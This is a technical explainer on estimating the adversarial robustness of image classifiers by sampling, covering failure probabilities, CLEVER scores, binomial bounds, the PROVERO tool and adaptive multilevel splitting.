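# Estimating adversarial robustness by sampling a classifier, and how the estimates fail

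## What the estimators try to measure

Sampling-based robustness estimation is a way to judge how easily small changes to an input alter a neural network classifier's prediction. The tester randomly perturbs an input many times, runs the network on each perturbed copy, and uses the results to estimate how robust the network is around that input. The concern dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier mislabel a picture.

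This led to two families of estimator. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating how often a random perturbation changes the prediction. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score, which estimates how steeply the network's output can change near the input and uses that to calculate a distance within which the prediction should not change.

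### Scores, perturbations and margins

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns K class scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x). It predicts the class with the highest score. Here the scores are the logits, the network's raw outputs before it rescales them into probabilities. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, and d is 784 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, 3,072 for the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, and 150,528 for a standard ImageNet photograph.

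The original input is x₀, and the classifier predicts class c for it. The perturbation ball contains every input within a distance ε of x₀, and its shape depends on how the tester measures distance. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on an image therefore lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps at the same time. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square.

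An adversarial example is a slightly perturbed input on which the prediction is no longer c. Some authors compare with the true label instead, which comes to the same thing whenever the network classified x₀ correctly. The margin records how far an input is from that point:

g(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x)

The prediction does not change while the margin g(x) is positive. Webb and colleagues negate the margin to get a failure score, s(x) = −g(x), and count any input with s(x) ≥ 0 as a failure, including ties. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses their definition.

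### Three quantities

The failure probability is the chance that a perturbed input X, drawn from a distribution p that the tester has stated, changes the prediction:

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. If p is uniform over the perturbation ball, the failure probability is the fraction of the ball's volume that adversarial examples occupy.

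The minimum adversarial distortion is the distance to the nearest adversarial example:

Δ_min = min { ‖x − x₀‖ : the prediction at x is not c }

The local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which the margin can change anywhere in a ball of radius R around x₀. For a smooth network it equals the largest gradient in that ball:

L = max over ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ R of ‖∇g(x)‖

The norm used to measure input distance determines the norm used for the gradient. For ℓ2 distance, the gradient is also measured in ℓ2. For ℓ∞ distance, it is measured in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, because all coordinates can change at once and their effects add up.

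Weng and colleagues connect the last two quantities. Moving a distance r from x₀ can lower the margin by at most L·r, so the margin cannot reach zero before r reaches g(x₀)/L. Hence

Δ_min ≥ min( g(x₀)/L , R )

with the cap at R because L covers only that ball. Where several classes compete, they compute a ratio for each and keep the smallest.

A two-dimensional example shows how much these quantities can differ. The point x₀ is at the origin, and the ℓ2 ball around it has radius 1. Classifier A fails only inside a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (0.11, 0), and its margin is min(1, 50(r − 0.01)), where r is the distance to that centre. Classifier B fails wherever x₁ ≥ 0.9, and its margin is 0.9 − x₁.

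| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, uniform noise | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Minimum adversarial distortion | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 50 | 1 |
| Margin at x₀ divided by that constant | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Under random noise, A fails about 187 times less often than B, but its nearest adversarial example is nine times closer, and both rankings are correct. In the Lipschitz row, A's bound of 0.02 is correct but pessimistic by a factor of five. This is because A's margin is flat except within 0.03 of the small disc's centre, and that region, which is 0.09% of the ball, determines the Lipschitz constant for the whole ball.

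### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

The common way to test a classifier is to attack it with an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradient of the margin downhill. If the attack finds one at distance r, then Δ_min is at most r, but a nearer one may exist. If the attack finds nothing, the tester learns even less; in the words of *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), "we have no idea whether one will be found".

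Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how loose such an upper bound can be. They attacked an MNIST network of fewer than 100 hidden neurons with a strong gradient-based method, then used a verifier to find the provably nearest adversarial examples. In ℓ∞ distance, the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average. In many cases, though, the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer, because gradient descent had got stuck in a local minimum. Starting it from random nearby points did not help much. This result is fairly favourable to attacks, but it comes from a very small network. The history of defences is less reassuring, as Carlini and colleagues note that attackers had already broken over half of the defences in papers accepted at one 2018 machine-learning conference.

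To claim security, by contrast, is to claim that no adversarial example exists within some distance, which requires a lower bound on Δ_min. Goodfellow (2018) starts from this point in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* and objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The inequality above gives a lower bound only if L is at least the true maximum. CLEVER uses a sampled estimate of L instead. If the estimate is too low, the score is too high and can exceed Δ_min. A tester who sampled gradients of classifier A and missed the steep patch would record a slope of zero everywhere and, after the cap, a safe distance of 1, when the true distance is 0.10.

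One failing sample proves that an adversarial example exists, and the tester can keep it as evidence, but a run without failures shows only that the failure probability is likely to be below some level.

### What a proof costs

A guaranteed lower bound requires a proof that covers every one of the infinitely many inputs in the ball. Exact verifiers can produce such proofs for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two linear phases. Once the verifier fixes the phase of every unit, the whole network is linear, and searching for an adversarial example becomes a routine linear program. However, n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

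In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier that delays this splitting as long as possible, and it handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that it still has to split over every combination in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm for it has a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of units. Carlini and colleagues ran into this difficulty on their tiny network, where only 38 of 90 searches for the nearest adversarial example finished under the ℓ∞ norm, and only 6 finished under the ℓ1 norm, which sums the changes to all coordinates.

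Verifiers have improved a great deal since the estimators appeared. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now solve all 186 properties in a set for 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The winning tool also solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, although some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change.

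So a network's size alone no longer rules out a proof of robustness, but running time still can, and it is hard to predict. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with the aim of making their robustness provable. The competition's winning tool checked 10,000 test images on each, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks took more than 1,000 seconds. For the worst network, the rate was 14.33%. The same tool solved 63.3% of a competition set of 60 problems from these networks, which was weighted towards slow ones. Such networks can also be inaccurate on unperturbed images. The two trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 correctly label only about 57% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

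The estimators give up proof so that they can apply more widely. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish a Boolean guarantee, where a verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample, from a statistical guarantee, which attaches an error tolerance to the claim. They place both families of estimator in the second category. Webb and colleagues also objected to Boolean guarantees because almost any useful classifier has some adversarial example, and finding one doesn't show how common such examples are.

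### Labels, scores and gradients

A query is one evaluation of the classifier, and the result depends on the tester's access. A label query returns only the predicted class. A score query returns all the class scores, from which the tester can compute the margin. A gradient query returns the slope of the margin with respect to each input coordinate. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing these slopes, requires the network's weights.

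Counting failures among random samples requires only labels. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues use when failures are too rare to count, requires scores because it selects samples by how close they are to failing. CLEVER requires the scores at x₀ and, for each competing class, gradients at every sampled point. Someone whose only access to a model is a remote interface that returns scores can therefore use the first two methods but not, in practice, CLEVER. Approximating a gradient by changing each coordinate slightly and measuring how the scores change would take 150,528 extra score queries per gradient for an ImageNet photograph.

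CLEVER's makers accept this restriction. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), their follow-up paper, has a section titled "CLEVER is a White-Box Evaluation Tool". White-box means that the user can see inside the network. The makers intend the score for a network's own designers, who know how it processes an input, including any preprocessing step that hides the gradient.

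### Noise or an opponent

What a tester should measure depends on where the perturbations will come from. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes to data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attack, following the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) poses the matching questions of how likely adversarial examples are in the ball and which one does the most damage.

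The failure probability measures the risk from accidental perturbations, provided that p resembles the perturbations the network will encounter. This condition matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that classifies slides of colorectal tissue with 90.68% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 77% under random changes of colour saturation and to 40% under motion blur. A failure probability estimated with uniform noise in a ball would not have predicted either drop.

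An opponent chooses a perturbation rather than drawing one from p. Someone trying to get malware past a detector needs only one adversarial example within reach, so the relevant measure is the minimum adversarial distortion, compared with the size of change the opponent can make. Against classifier A, an opponent who can move the input by 0.10 in a chosen direction always succeeds, even though noise succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls the probabilistic view the more practical one. That seems right when no opponent chooses the perturbation, as with a camera in bad weather.

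If the scores are continuous and the noise can reach every part of the ball, the two questions share one answer, because a failure probability of exactly zero means that no input in the ball has a negative margin. But no finite number of samples can establish that the probability is exactly zero. The algorithm of Webb and colleagues stops when its running estimate falls below a preset threshold, and then reports zero. A tester worried about accidents can set the threshold low enough that the remaining risk is acceptable, but an opponent can use an adversarial region of any size. In an input with thousands of dimensions, a region whose probability is far below the threshold can still lie very close to x₀.

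## Estimating failure probability by direct sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is plain Monte Carlo estimation. The tester draws N perturbed inputs independently from the stated distribution p, makes a label query at each, and counts the k inputs on which the prediction has changed. The estimate, k/N, is right on average for any network and any distribution the tester can sample from, and its error does not depend on the number of input dimensions.

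### How many queries a count needs

Let q be the true failure probability. The count k then follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate k/N has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/N). Dividing by q gives the relative error:

relative error = √( (1 − q) / (Nq) )

For small q this is close to 1/√(Nq), where Nq is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. Classifier B in the two-dimensional example fails under 1.9% of random perturbations, so about 5,250 queries are enough. Classifier A fails under 0.01%, so it requires about a million queries.

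When failures are very few, the standard deviation is a poor guide, because the tester has to calculate it from the estimate itself. After a run with no failures, the estimate is 0 and so is its calculated standard deviation, which looks like certainty. An exact binomial bound avoids this problem. For a confidence level of 1 − α, the upper bound u is the failure probability at which a run of N queries would have a chance of exactly α of producing k failures or fewer:

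Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = α

With no failures, only the first term remains, so (1 − u)ᴺ = α and u ≈ ln(1/α)/N. The bound is about 3/N at 95% confidence and about 4.6/N at 99%. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/N.

A million queries without a failure show only that the failure probability q is below 3 × 10⁻⁶. Showing that q is below 10⁻¹² takes about 3 × 10¹² queries. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.003 seconds per query for large ImageNet classifiers on a graphics processor. At that speed the run would take about 285 years, which is why adaptive multilevel splitting was developed.

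The 95% is a property of the procedure, not of the network. If q were 3/N or more, N random queries would produce no failures at most 5% of the time. Classifier A, for example, has no failures in 10,000 random queries 37% of the time, and none in 30,000 queries 5% of the time. The 95% also holds only if the tester fixes N in advance. Someone who keeps sampling and stops as soon as the bound looks good has had many chances to be wrong.

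Some published methods use very small samples. *Get Global Guarantees* rightly criticises one that takes the raw failure rate among 100 samples per input, since 100 clean samples still allow a failure probability of 3%. It recommends an exact binomial test instead, and prefers this to a common approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, but its example does not support that preference. In the example, 2 of 30 samples fail, and the tester wants to show that the failure probability is at most 1%. The exact test does not support this claim. The approximate interval starts at 1.53%, so it lies wholly above 1% and is evidence against the claim, although the paper counts it as support. The two methods therefore agree in this case. With no failures, the approximation gives a bound of about 3.3/N, which is slightly more cautious than the exact one.

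### PROVERO: testing against a threshold

A tester may only need to know whether q is acceptably low. Baluta and colleagues built a tool called PROVERO to answer this using only label queries. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerated gap η and an error chance δ. PROVERO answers Yes if q is at most θ and No if q is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If q is between these two values, either answer is acceptable. A Yes is therefore evidence only that q is at most θ + η.

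The building block is a test that separates two levels, θ₁ and θ₂. It draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples and checks whether the observed failure rate falls below or above a cut-off between the levels. Because the squared distance between the levels is in the denominator, levels that are far apart are cheap to separate. PROVERO tries the cheap tests first:

1. It tests a wide interval below θ. If q turns out to be below the interval's lower end, q must also be below θ, and PROVERO answers Yes.
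2. It tests a wide interval above θ + η. If q turns out to be above the interval's upper end, PROVERO answers No.
3. If neither test settles the question, it halves both intervals, keeping the end nearest the threshold fixed, and tries again.
4. Once both intervals have shrunk to width η, it runs one last test between θ and θ + η.

The chance of an error grows with the number of tests, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it could run and limits each test's error probability to the result.

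Choosing the tests adaptively takes far fewer queries when the true failure probability q is far from the threshold θ. Baluta and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and q = 0.3. A test between 0.03 and 0.06 cannot give a Yes, and a test between 0.15 and 0.25 then gives a No. They calculate that this takes 4,246 queries. By their formula, going straight to the last test, between 0.1 and 0.101, would take about 4.6 million.

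PROVERO was tested on 33 MNIST classifiers with up to 88,500 hidden units and five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million. Across 36,971 test cases, it failed to reach an answer in under 5% of the MNIST cases, with a time limit of 600 seconds, and in under 2% of the ImageNet cases, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. On the same networks, the verifier ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet classifiers and was inconclusive for more than half of the MNIST inputs once the ℓ∞ radius passed 0.05. PROVERO reached an answer in over 95% of the cases where ERAN could not, although the question it had to answer was easier.

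On the MNIST networks, with θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, PROVERO used 80,424 queries on average, with a median of 83,121. For three of the ImageNet networks, with θ = η = 0.001, the averages were between about 645,000 and 664,000. Baluta and colleagues describe the MNIST figure as 687 times fewer than direct estimation needs. This comparison overstates the advantage of the adaptive method, because their direct estimate uses 55 million samples, a number that doesn't take into account that q is small. PROVERO's own basic test, run once between θ and θ + η at the same confidence, needs only about 19,000 samples.

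With these settings θ is smaller than η, so PROVERO skips every test that could give an early Yes. A robust network has to go through ten tests that can only give an early No, which use about 53,500 queries, and then the last test, which uses about 29,600. The total is almost exactly the reported median, so the early tests saved no queries in at least half of the runs. The resulting Yes supports the claim that q is at most 0.0011. A tester could reach the same conclusion at 99% confidence with about 4,200 queries if none of them failed. This shorter test is less dependable, because a network with q = 0.0001 would fail at least once in 4,200 queries about a third of the time.

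Baluta and colleagues also used PROVERO to measure what they call an input's adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which PROVERO still returns Yes with θ = 0.001. Over 25 images per network, adversarial hardness had an average correlation of 0.86 with the distances found by one gradient-based attack and 0.84 with those found by another, though the second correlation was only 0.39 for one network. They suggest using adversarial hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but the evidence for this is indirect because they calculated the correlations across images within each network. The hardness and the attack distance can also differ greatly in size even when they are highly correlated.

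Formal verification can bound a failure probability without any chance of error. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into regions, use formal verification to identify safe and unsafe ones, and add up the probabilities of each kind to get a guaranteed range for the failure probability. Samples help locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, but the guarantee does not depend on them.

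### The choice of perturbation distribution

The estimated failure probability depends on the distribution p, so two testers who use the same network, input and radius can get different answers if they sample differently. In high dimensions, even uniform sampling from an ℓ2 ball tests almost exclusively perturbations close to the maximum size. This is because the share of a d-dimensional ball's volume that lies within a fraction r of its radius from the center is rᵈ. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 0.15% of the radius.

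Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that the distribution should reflect the kinds of perturbation the tester cares about and give some weight to all of them. It need not model real perturbations accurately, which is usually impossible. If large perturbations are a concern, for instance, a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy is suitable. This is sensible advice for deciding what to test, but the resulting estimate does not predict how often the classifier will fail in use.

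Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, try to remove the choice. Probabilistic robustness is the usual name for 1 − q, the probability that the prediction survives. They replace the single distribution with a set 𝒫 of distributions that stay within the perturbation ball, and take the worst result. In terms of failures, the quantity is

q* = sup over ω in 𝒫 of P(the prediction at x₀ + E is wrong), with E drawn from ω

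What q* measures depends on how large 𝒫 is. If 𝒫 contains every distribution, q* is 1 whenever an adversarial example exists, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on such an example. The measure then coincides with robustness to attack. If 𝒫 contains only one distribution, q* is the ordinary failure probability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the measure always lies between these two cases.

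To estimate q*, the method searches a limited family of distributions called Gaussian mixtures, each a weighted combination of several bell-shaped distributions. A small auxiliary network sets the centres, shapes and weights of these components. The procedure samples a coarse perturbation, enlarges it to the size of the image, and squashes it so that it stays inside the ball. Gradient descent on the training images adjusts the auxiliary network to lower the classifier's margin, so this stage requires access to gradients. The estimator then freezes the learned distribution and counts failures on test images.

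At an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, two CIFAR-10 classifiers failed at these rates on images that they classified correctly without noise:

| Noise distribution | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Gaussian | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Laplace | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Learned mixture | 23.7% | 25.5% |

Replacing uniform noise with Gaussian noise raised the failure rate by more than half, and using the learned distribution raised it several-fold. A strong attack succeeded on every image.

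The learned failure rate, like the result of an attack, does not rule out a worse one, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to find a model's minimum robustness. The search covers only part of 𝒫, and gradient descent may miss the worst distribution even in that part. Their own results show that it does. They prove that letting the noise depend on the image cannot lower the worst failure rate, yet with seven clouds on ResNet18, noise that depended on the image produced failures only 15.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for noise that ignored it. In an appendix, a version that skips the enlarging step and adapts the noise to each class reaches 63.1% on the same network at the same radius. They left this version out of the main experiments because it was unstable and needed a lot of computation.

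### From one input to a whole dataset

A failure probability of this kind belongs to one input. For a verdict on the whole classifier, the tester can average it over the inputs the classifier will meet:

Q = E[ q(X₀) ], with X₀ drawn from the data distribution

Wang, Webb and Rainforth compare predictions with the true label, because otherwise a classifier that always gave the same wrong answer would look perfectly robust. Q therefore includes mistakes the classifier makes without noise. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network was 92.9% accurate on clean test images and 89.4% accurate under uniform noise with an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255, so Q was 10.6%, compared with an error rate of 7.1% on clean images. With noise about three times as large, accuracy fell to 57.6%.

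Wang, Webb and Rainforth explain why Q is easier to estimate than a single q, and why it doesn't require an accurate q for every input. A few fragile inputs usually account for most of the average, and their failures are common enough for sampling to find. The other inputs contribute so little that a large relative error in their estimates barely affects Q. Errors on different inputs also tend to cancel out. Wang et al. found that one random perturbation per input was often enough in practice.

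The variance of the estimate makes the same point. Suppose the tester can afford B queries and spends C of them on each of B/C inputs. Then

variance = (C · V_between + V_within) / B

where V_between is the variance of q from one input to another and V_within is the average of q(1 − q). The smallest variance comes from C = 1, as long as there are enough inputs to go round. Imagine a classifier that fails half the time on 1% of inputs and with probability 10⁻⁹ on the others. Its average failure probability is 0.5%. One perturbation of each of 10,000 inputs produces about 50 failures and a relative error of about 14%. To measure q that precisely for just one of the robust inputs would take about 50 billion queries.

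The average is easy to estimate here only because the fragile inputs dominate it. If every input had a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, Q would also be 10⁻⁹, and estimating it by counting failures would be as impractical as before. A low Q also doesn't guarantee that a particular input is robust. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) takes a similar dataset-wide approach to a network's mean squared error. It treats the network as a black box and calculates an upper bound on the error under random noise that should hold with high probability.

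*Get Global Guarantees* studies the same average under the name tower robustness. This is T = 1 − Q, the probability of a correct prediction when the tester picks a random input and then a uniformly random point in its perturbation ball. The paper sets out to bound T using separate tests on individual inputs. For each input, an exact binomial test decides whether the failure probability is at most κ, with an error chance of at most α. If A is the probability that a random input passes, then

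(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α) < T < 1 − κ + κA/(1 − α)

The proof first uses α to bound the difference between A and the share of inputs that truly meet the standard, since some inputs pass or fail by mistake. It then derives the lower bound from the fact that inputs that truly meet the standard get correct predictions at least 1 − κ of the time. The other inputs fail more than κ of the time, which gives the upper bound. A sign error in the first step makes the lower bound weaker than necessary, though still valid. The denominator should be 1 − α.

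An input with a formal proof of robustness also counts as meeting the standard, so a tester can use sampling only where the verifier runs out of time. The paper applies the bounds to networks from six training methods, using 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The highest lower bound on CIFAR-10 was just over 90.6%, for a network trained to withstand random perturbations. A network trained against attacks came second, at slightly above 80%.

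These bounds are loose, however. With the paper's default settings of κ = α = 0.1, a network that passes on every input gets a lower bound of only 73.6%, or 90% with the sign corrected. A tester who only wants to bound T can get a much tighter bound with less work. One random perturbation of one random input is a trial that succeeds with probability T, so the exact binomial bound applies to T directly. If 10,000 such trials produce no failures, T is above 99.97% at 95% confidence. If 1,000 of them fail, T is above about 89.5%. Testing each input separately takes more queries, but it makes sense when the tester also wants to know which inputs are fragile.

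## Adaptive multilevel splitting for rare misclassifications

Direct sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because almost every query returns the original class. The class scores provide more information. Two perturbed inputs may both keep the original prediction, but if one has a margin of 5 and the other a margin of 0.1, the second is usually a better place to look for a failure. Adaptive multilevel splitting keeps the perturbations with the smallest margins, copies them, moves the copies at random, and repeats this until enough of them fail. The fraction of samples kept in each round is used to estimate how rare failures are.

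The calculation uses a sequence of levels for the failure score, −∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K = 0. An input that reaches zero has also passed every lower level, so

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K, where P_k = P( s(X) ≥ L_k given that s(X) ≥ L_{k−1} )

A failure probability of 10⁻¹² can be written as a product of twelve factors of 0.1. Each factor is easy to measure, since 10,000 independent samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of 3%.

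### From particle physics to classifiers

Splitting began as a way to simulate particle transmission. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Whenever a simulated particle entered a more important region, Kahn and Harris replaced it with two independent particles, each with half its weight.

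Glasserman and colleagues showed that splitting works best when, on average, one copy of each particle reaches the next level. If one in ten gets there, each particle should have ten copies. Making too many copies causes the number of particles to grow geometrically from level to level, while making too few leaves the method hardly better than direct sampling. Their proof assumes that a particle can cross each level in a limited number of ways, and they caution that splitting has limitations in higher-dimensional problems. An image can reach a given failure score in countless ways, some much closer to a misclassification than others.

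Fixed levels are difficult to choose when the tester can only query the function. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, presented an efficient algorithm for such black boxes and demonstrated it on a problem in digital watermarking, the hiding of identifying marks in media files. Cérou, del Moral and colleagues (2012), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation*, also worked on watermarking and set the levels adaptively from the samples. Webb and colleagues adapted the 2011 algorithm to neural networks. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies splitting to failures in communication networks.

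The main alternative is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes failures common and then reweights the results. Webb and colleagues rejected it because it scales poorly with the number of input dimensions. It also requires a good guess about where the failures are, and a bad guess can make it less accurate than direct sampling.

### The algorithm

The tester chooses the perturbation distribution p, the number of samples N, the fraction ρ to keep at each level, the number of moves M and a stopping threshold P_min. The algorithm then runs as follows:

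1. Draw N independent perturbed inputs from p and make a score query at each.
2. Sort the samples by failure score and set the next level, L_k, at the score of the sample ranked ρN from the top. If that score is above zero, set L_k to zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of samples that score at least L_k.
4. If the running estimate is now below P_min, stop and return zero.
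5. Discard every sample below L_k, and draw N new samples from the survivors at random, with replacement.
6. Move each sample M times with the Metropolis–Hastings method, which never lets it fall below L_k.
7. If L_k is zero, stop and return the running estimate, together with the samples, which are now all adversarial examples. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Classifier B from the two-dimensional example fails wherever x₁ ≥ 0.9, so its failure score is x₁ − 0.9. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 highest-scoring samples are those with x₁ above about 0.687, so the first level is about −0.213. The algorithm makes an average of ten copies of each of these samples and spreads them over the part of the disc where x₁ exceeds 0.687. About 18.7% of the copies then lie beyond 0.9. Since this is more than a tenth, the next level is zero and the run ends with an estimate of 0.1 × 0.187, or 1.9%.

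As long as no two samples have the same score, every factor except the last equals ρ. The run therefore estimates only the number of levels needed to reach zero and the fraction of samples that reach it in the last step.

Equal factors also give the most accurate estimate for a given number of levels. In the ideal case, the relative variance is proportional to the sum of (1 − P_k)/P_k over the levels. Guyader (2016), in the talk *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, shows that this sum is smallest when all the factors are equal. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, two factors of 0.01 give a sum of 198, while factors of 0.1 and 0.001 give 1,008, about five times the variance.

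### Metropolis–Hastings moves

After the resampling in step 5, the 10,000 samples are copies of only about 1,000 different inputs. The next factor, however, requires samples that are spread over the whole region above the current level, in proportion to p. The tester has no direct way to draw from this region. Metropolis–Hastings moves each sample through it with a random walk. A single move has three parts:

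1. Propose a new input x′ near the current input x, using a proposal distribution g.
2. Make a score query at x′. If its failure score is below L_k, reject the proposal and leave the sample at x.
3. Otherwise, move the sample to x′ with probability min( 1, p(x′)g(x | x′) / (p(x)g(x′ | x)) ), and leave it at x if the move is rejected.

When the noise is uniform and the proposal is as likely to go from x to x′ as from x′ to x, the sample moves to x′ if x′ is inside the perturbation ball and at or above the level, and otherwise stays at x. Because moves in both directions are equally likely, samples that already have the right distribution keep it. Copies that start together gradually become independent of their starting point.

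Guyader explains that large proposed steps are mostly rejected, while small ones move the samples slowly. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size separately for each sample, aiming for an acceptance rate of 23.4%. After each round of M moves, they halve a sample's step size if its acceptance rate was too low and increase it by 2% if the rate was too high.

Even at this rate, 1,000 proposals, of which 234 succeed, take a sample only about 15 step lengths away, because a random walk of n steps usually ends about √n step lengths from where it began. Webb and colleagues suggest speeding this up with methods that use gradients to choose the moves.

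### Error and cost

If every level began with N fresh, independent samples from the right region, the relative error would be about

√( (1/N) · Σ (1 − P_k)/P_k )

With ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹² takes twelve levels, each of which adds 9/10,000 to the relative variance. The total is 0.0108, which gives a relative error of about 10%. Each level requires N × M = 10⁷ score queries, so the run takes about 1.2 × 10⁸. The moves after the last level only refresh the adversarial examples, so a tester who just wants the probability can skip them.

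Direct sampling needs about 9 × 10¹³ label queries for the same accuracy, nearly 800,000 times as many as splitting. At Baluta and colleagues' 0.003 seconds per query, splitting would take about four days and direct sampling about 8,800 years.

The advantage of splitting over direct sampling grows as failures become rarer. At a failure probability of 10⁻²⁴, the splitting run needs twice as many levels and twice as much computation, and its ideal error rises only from 10% to 15%. For a fixed relative error, the computation needed grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the failure probability for splitting, but with the reciprocal of that probability for direct sampling.

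Direct sampling needs fewer queries than splitting when failures are common. With the same settings and a failure probability of 0.001, splitting uses 3 × 10⁷ queries to reach an error of about 5%, while direct sampling needs about 370,000. The two methods need the same number of queries for the same error when the failure probability is about 4 in a million. It therefore makes sense to start with direct sampling and switch to splitting only if direct sampling finds too few failures.

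The choice of ρ makes surprisingly little difference in the ideal case. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹², with M = 1,000:

| Fraction kept, ρ | Levels | Queries with N = 10,000 | Relative error | Relative error with 1.2 × 10⁸ queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4.0 × 10⁸ | 6.3% | 11.5% |

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, find that discarding only the worst sample in each round minimizes both variance and computation. They count only the computation needed to replace discarded samples, whereas Webb and colleagues move every sample at every level to reduce the correlations between them. With 1.2 × 10⁸ queries, the one-at-a-time version would have an ideal error of about 8%, but it would have to make nearly all of those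 queries one after another. With ρ = 0.1, a graphics processor can move all 10,000 samples at once, if they fit in its memory, so the run takes only 12,000 successive steps.

### When the estimate is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true value. Bréhier and colleagues prove that adaptive multilevel splitting is unbiased for any number of samples and any number discarded per round, under two assumptions. The algorithm must draw independent samples from the exact conditional distribution above each level, and the failure score must have a continuous distribution below zero, so that ties never occur.

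The case with one discarded sample per round shows why. Let q be the failure probability, and replace each failure score with −ln of the probability that a random perturbation scores higher. The new scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 for any network, and the algorithm must reach a score of −ln q. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the distances of the surviving samples above any level have the same distribution.

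With N samples, the lowest is on average 1/N above the current level, so the levels rise in random steps of that average size. The number of rounds J before they reach the target then follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln q. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, and the standard formula for a Poisson variable gives

E[ (1 − 1/N)ᴶ ] = exp( (−N ln q) × (−1/N) ) = q

Guyader and colleagues used the same connection with Poisson processes to describe the exact distribution of their estimates.

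This calculation does not include the network or the number of input dimensions, so in the ideal case a splitting run is equally accurate for a tiny network and a huge one with the same failure probability. Any other difference in how hard two networks are to test comes from the Metropolis–Hastings moves or from ties in the score, which occur where a network's output is flat.

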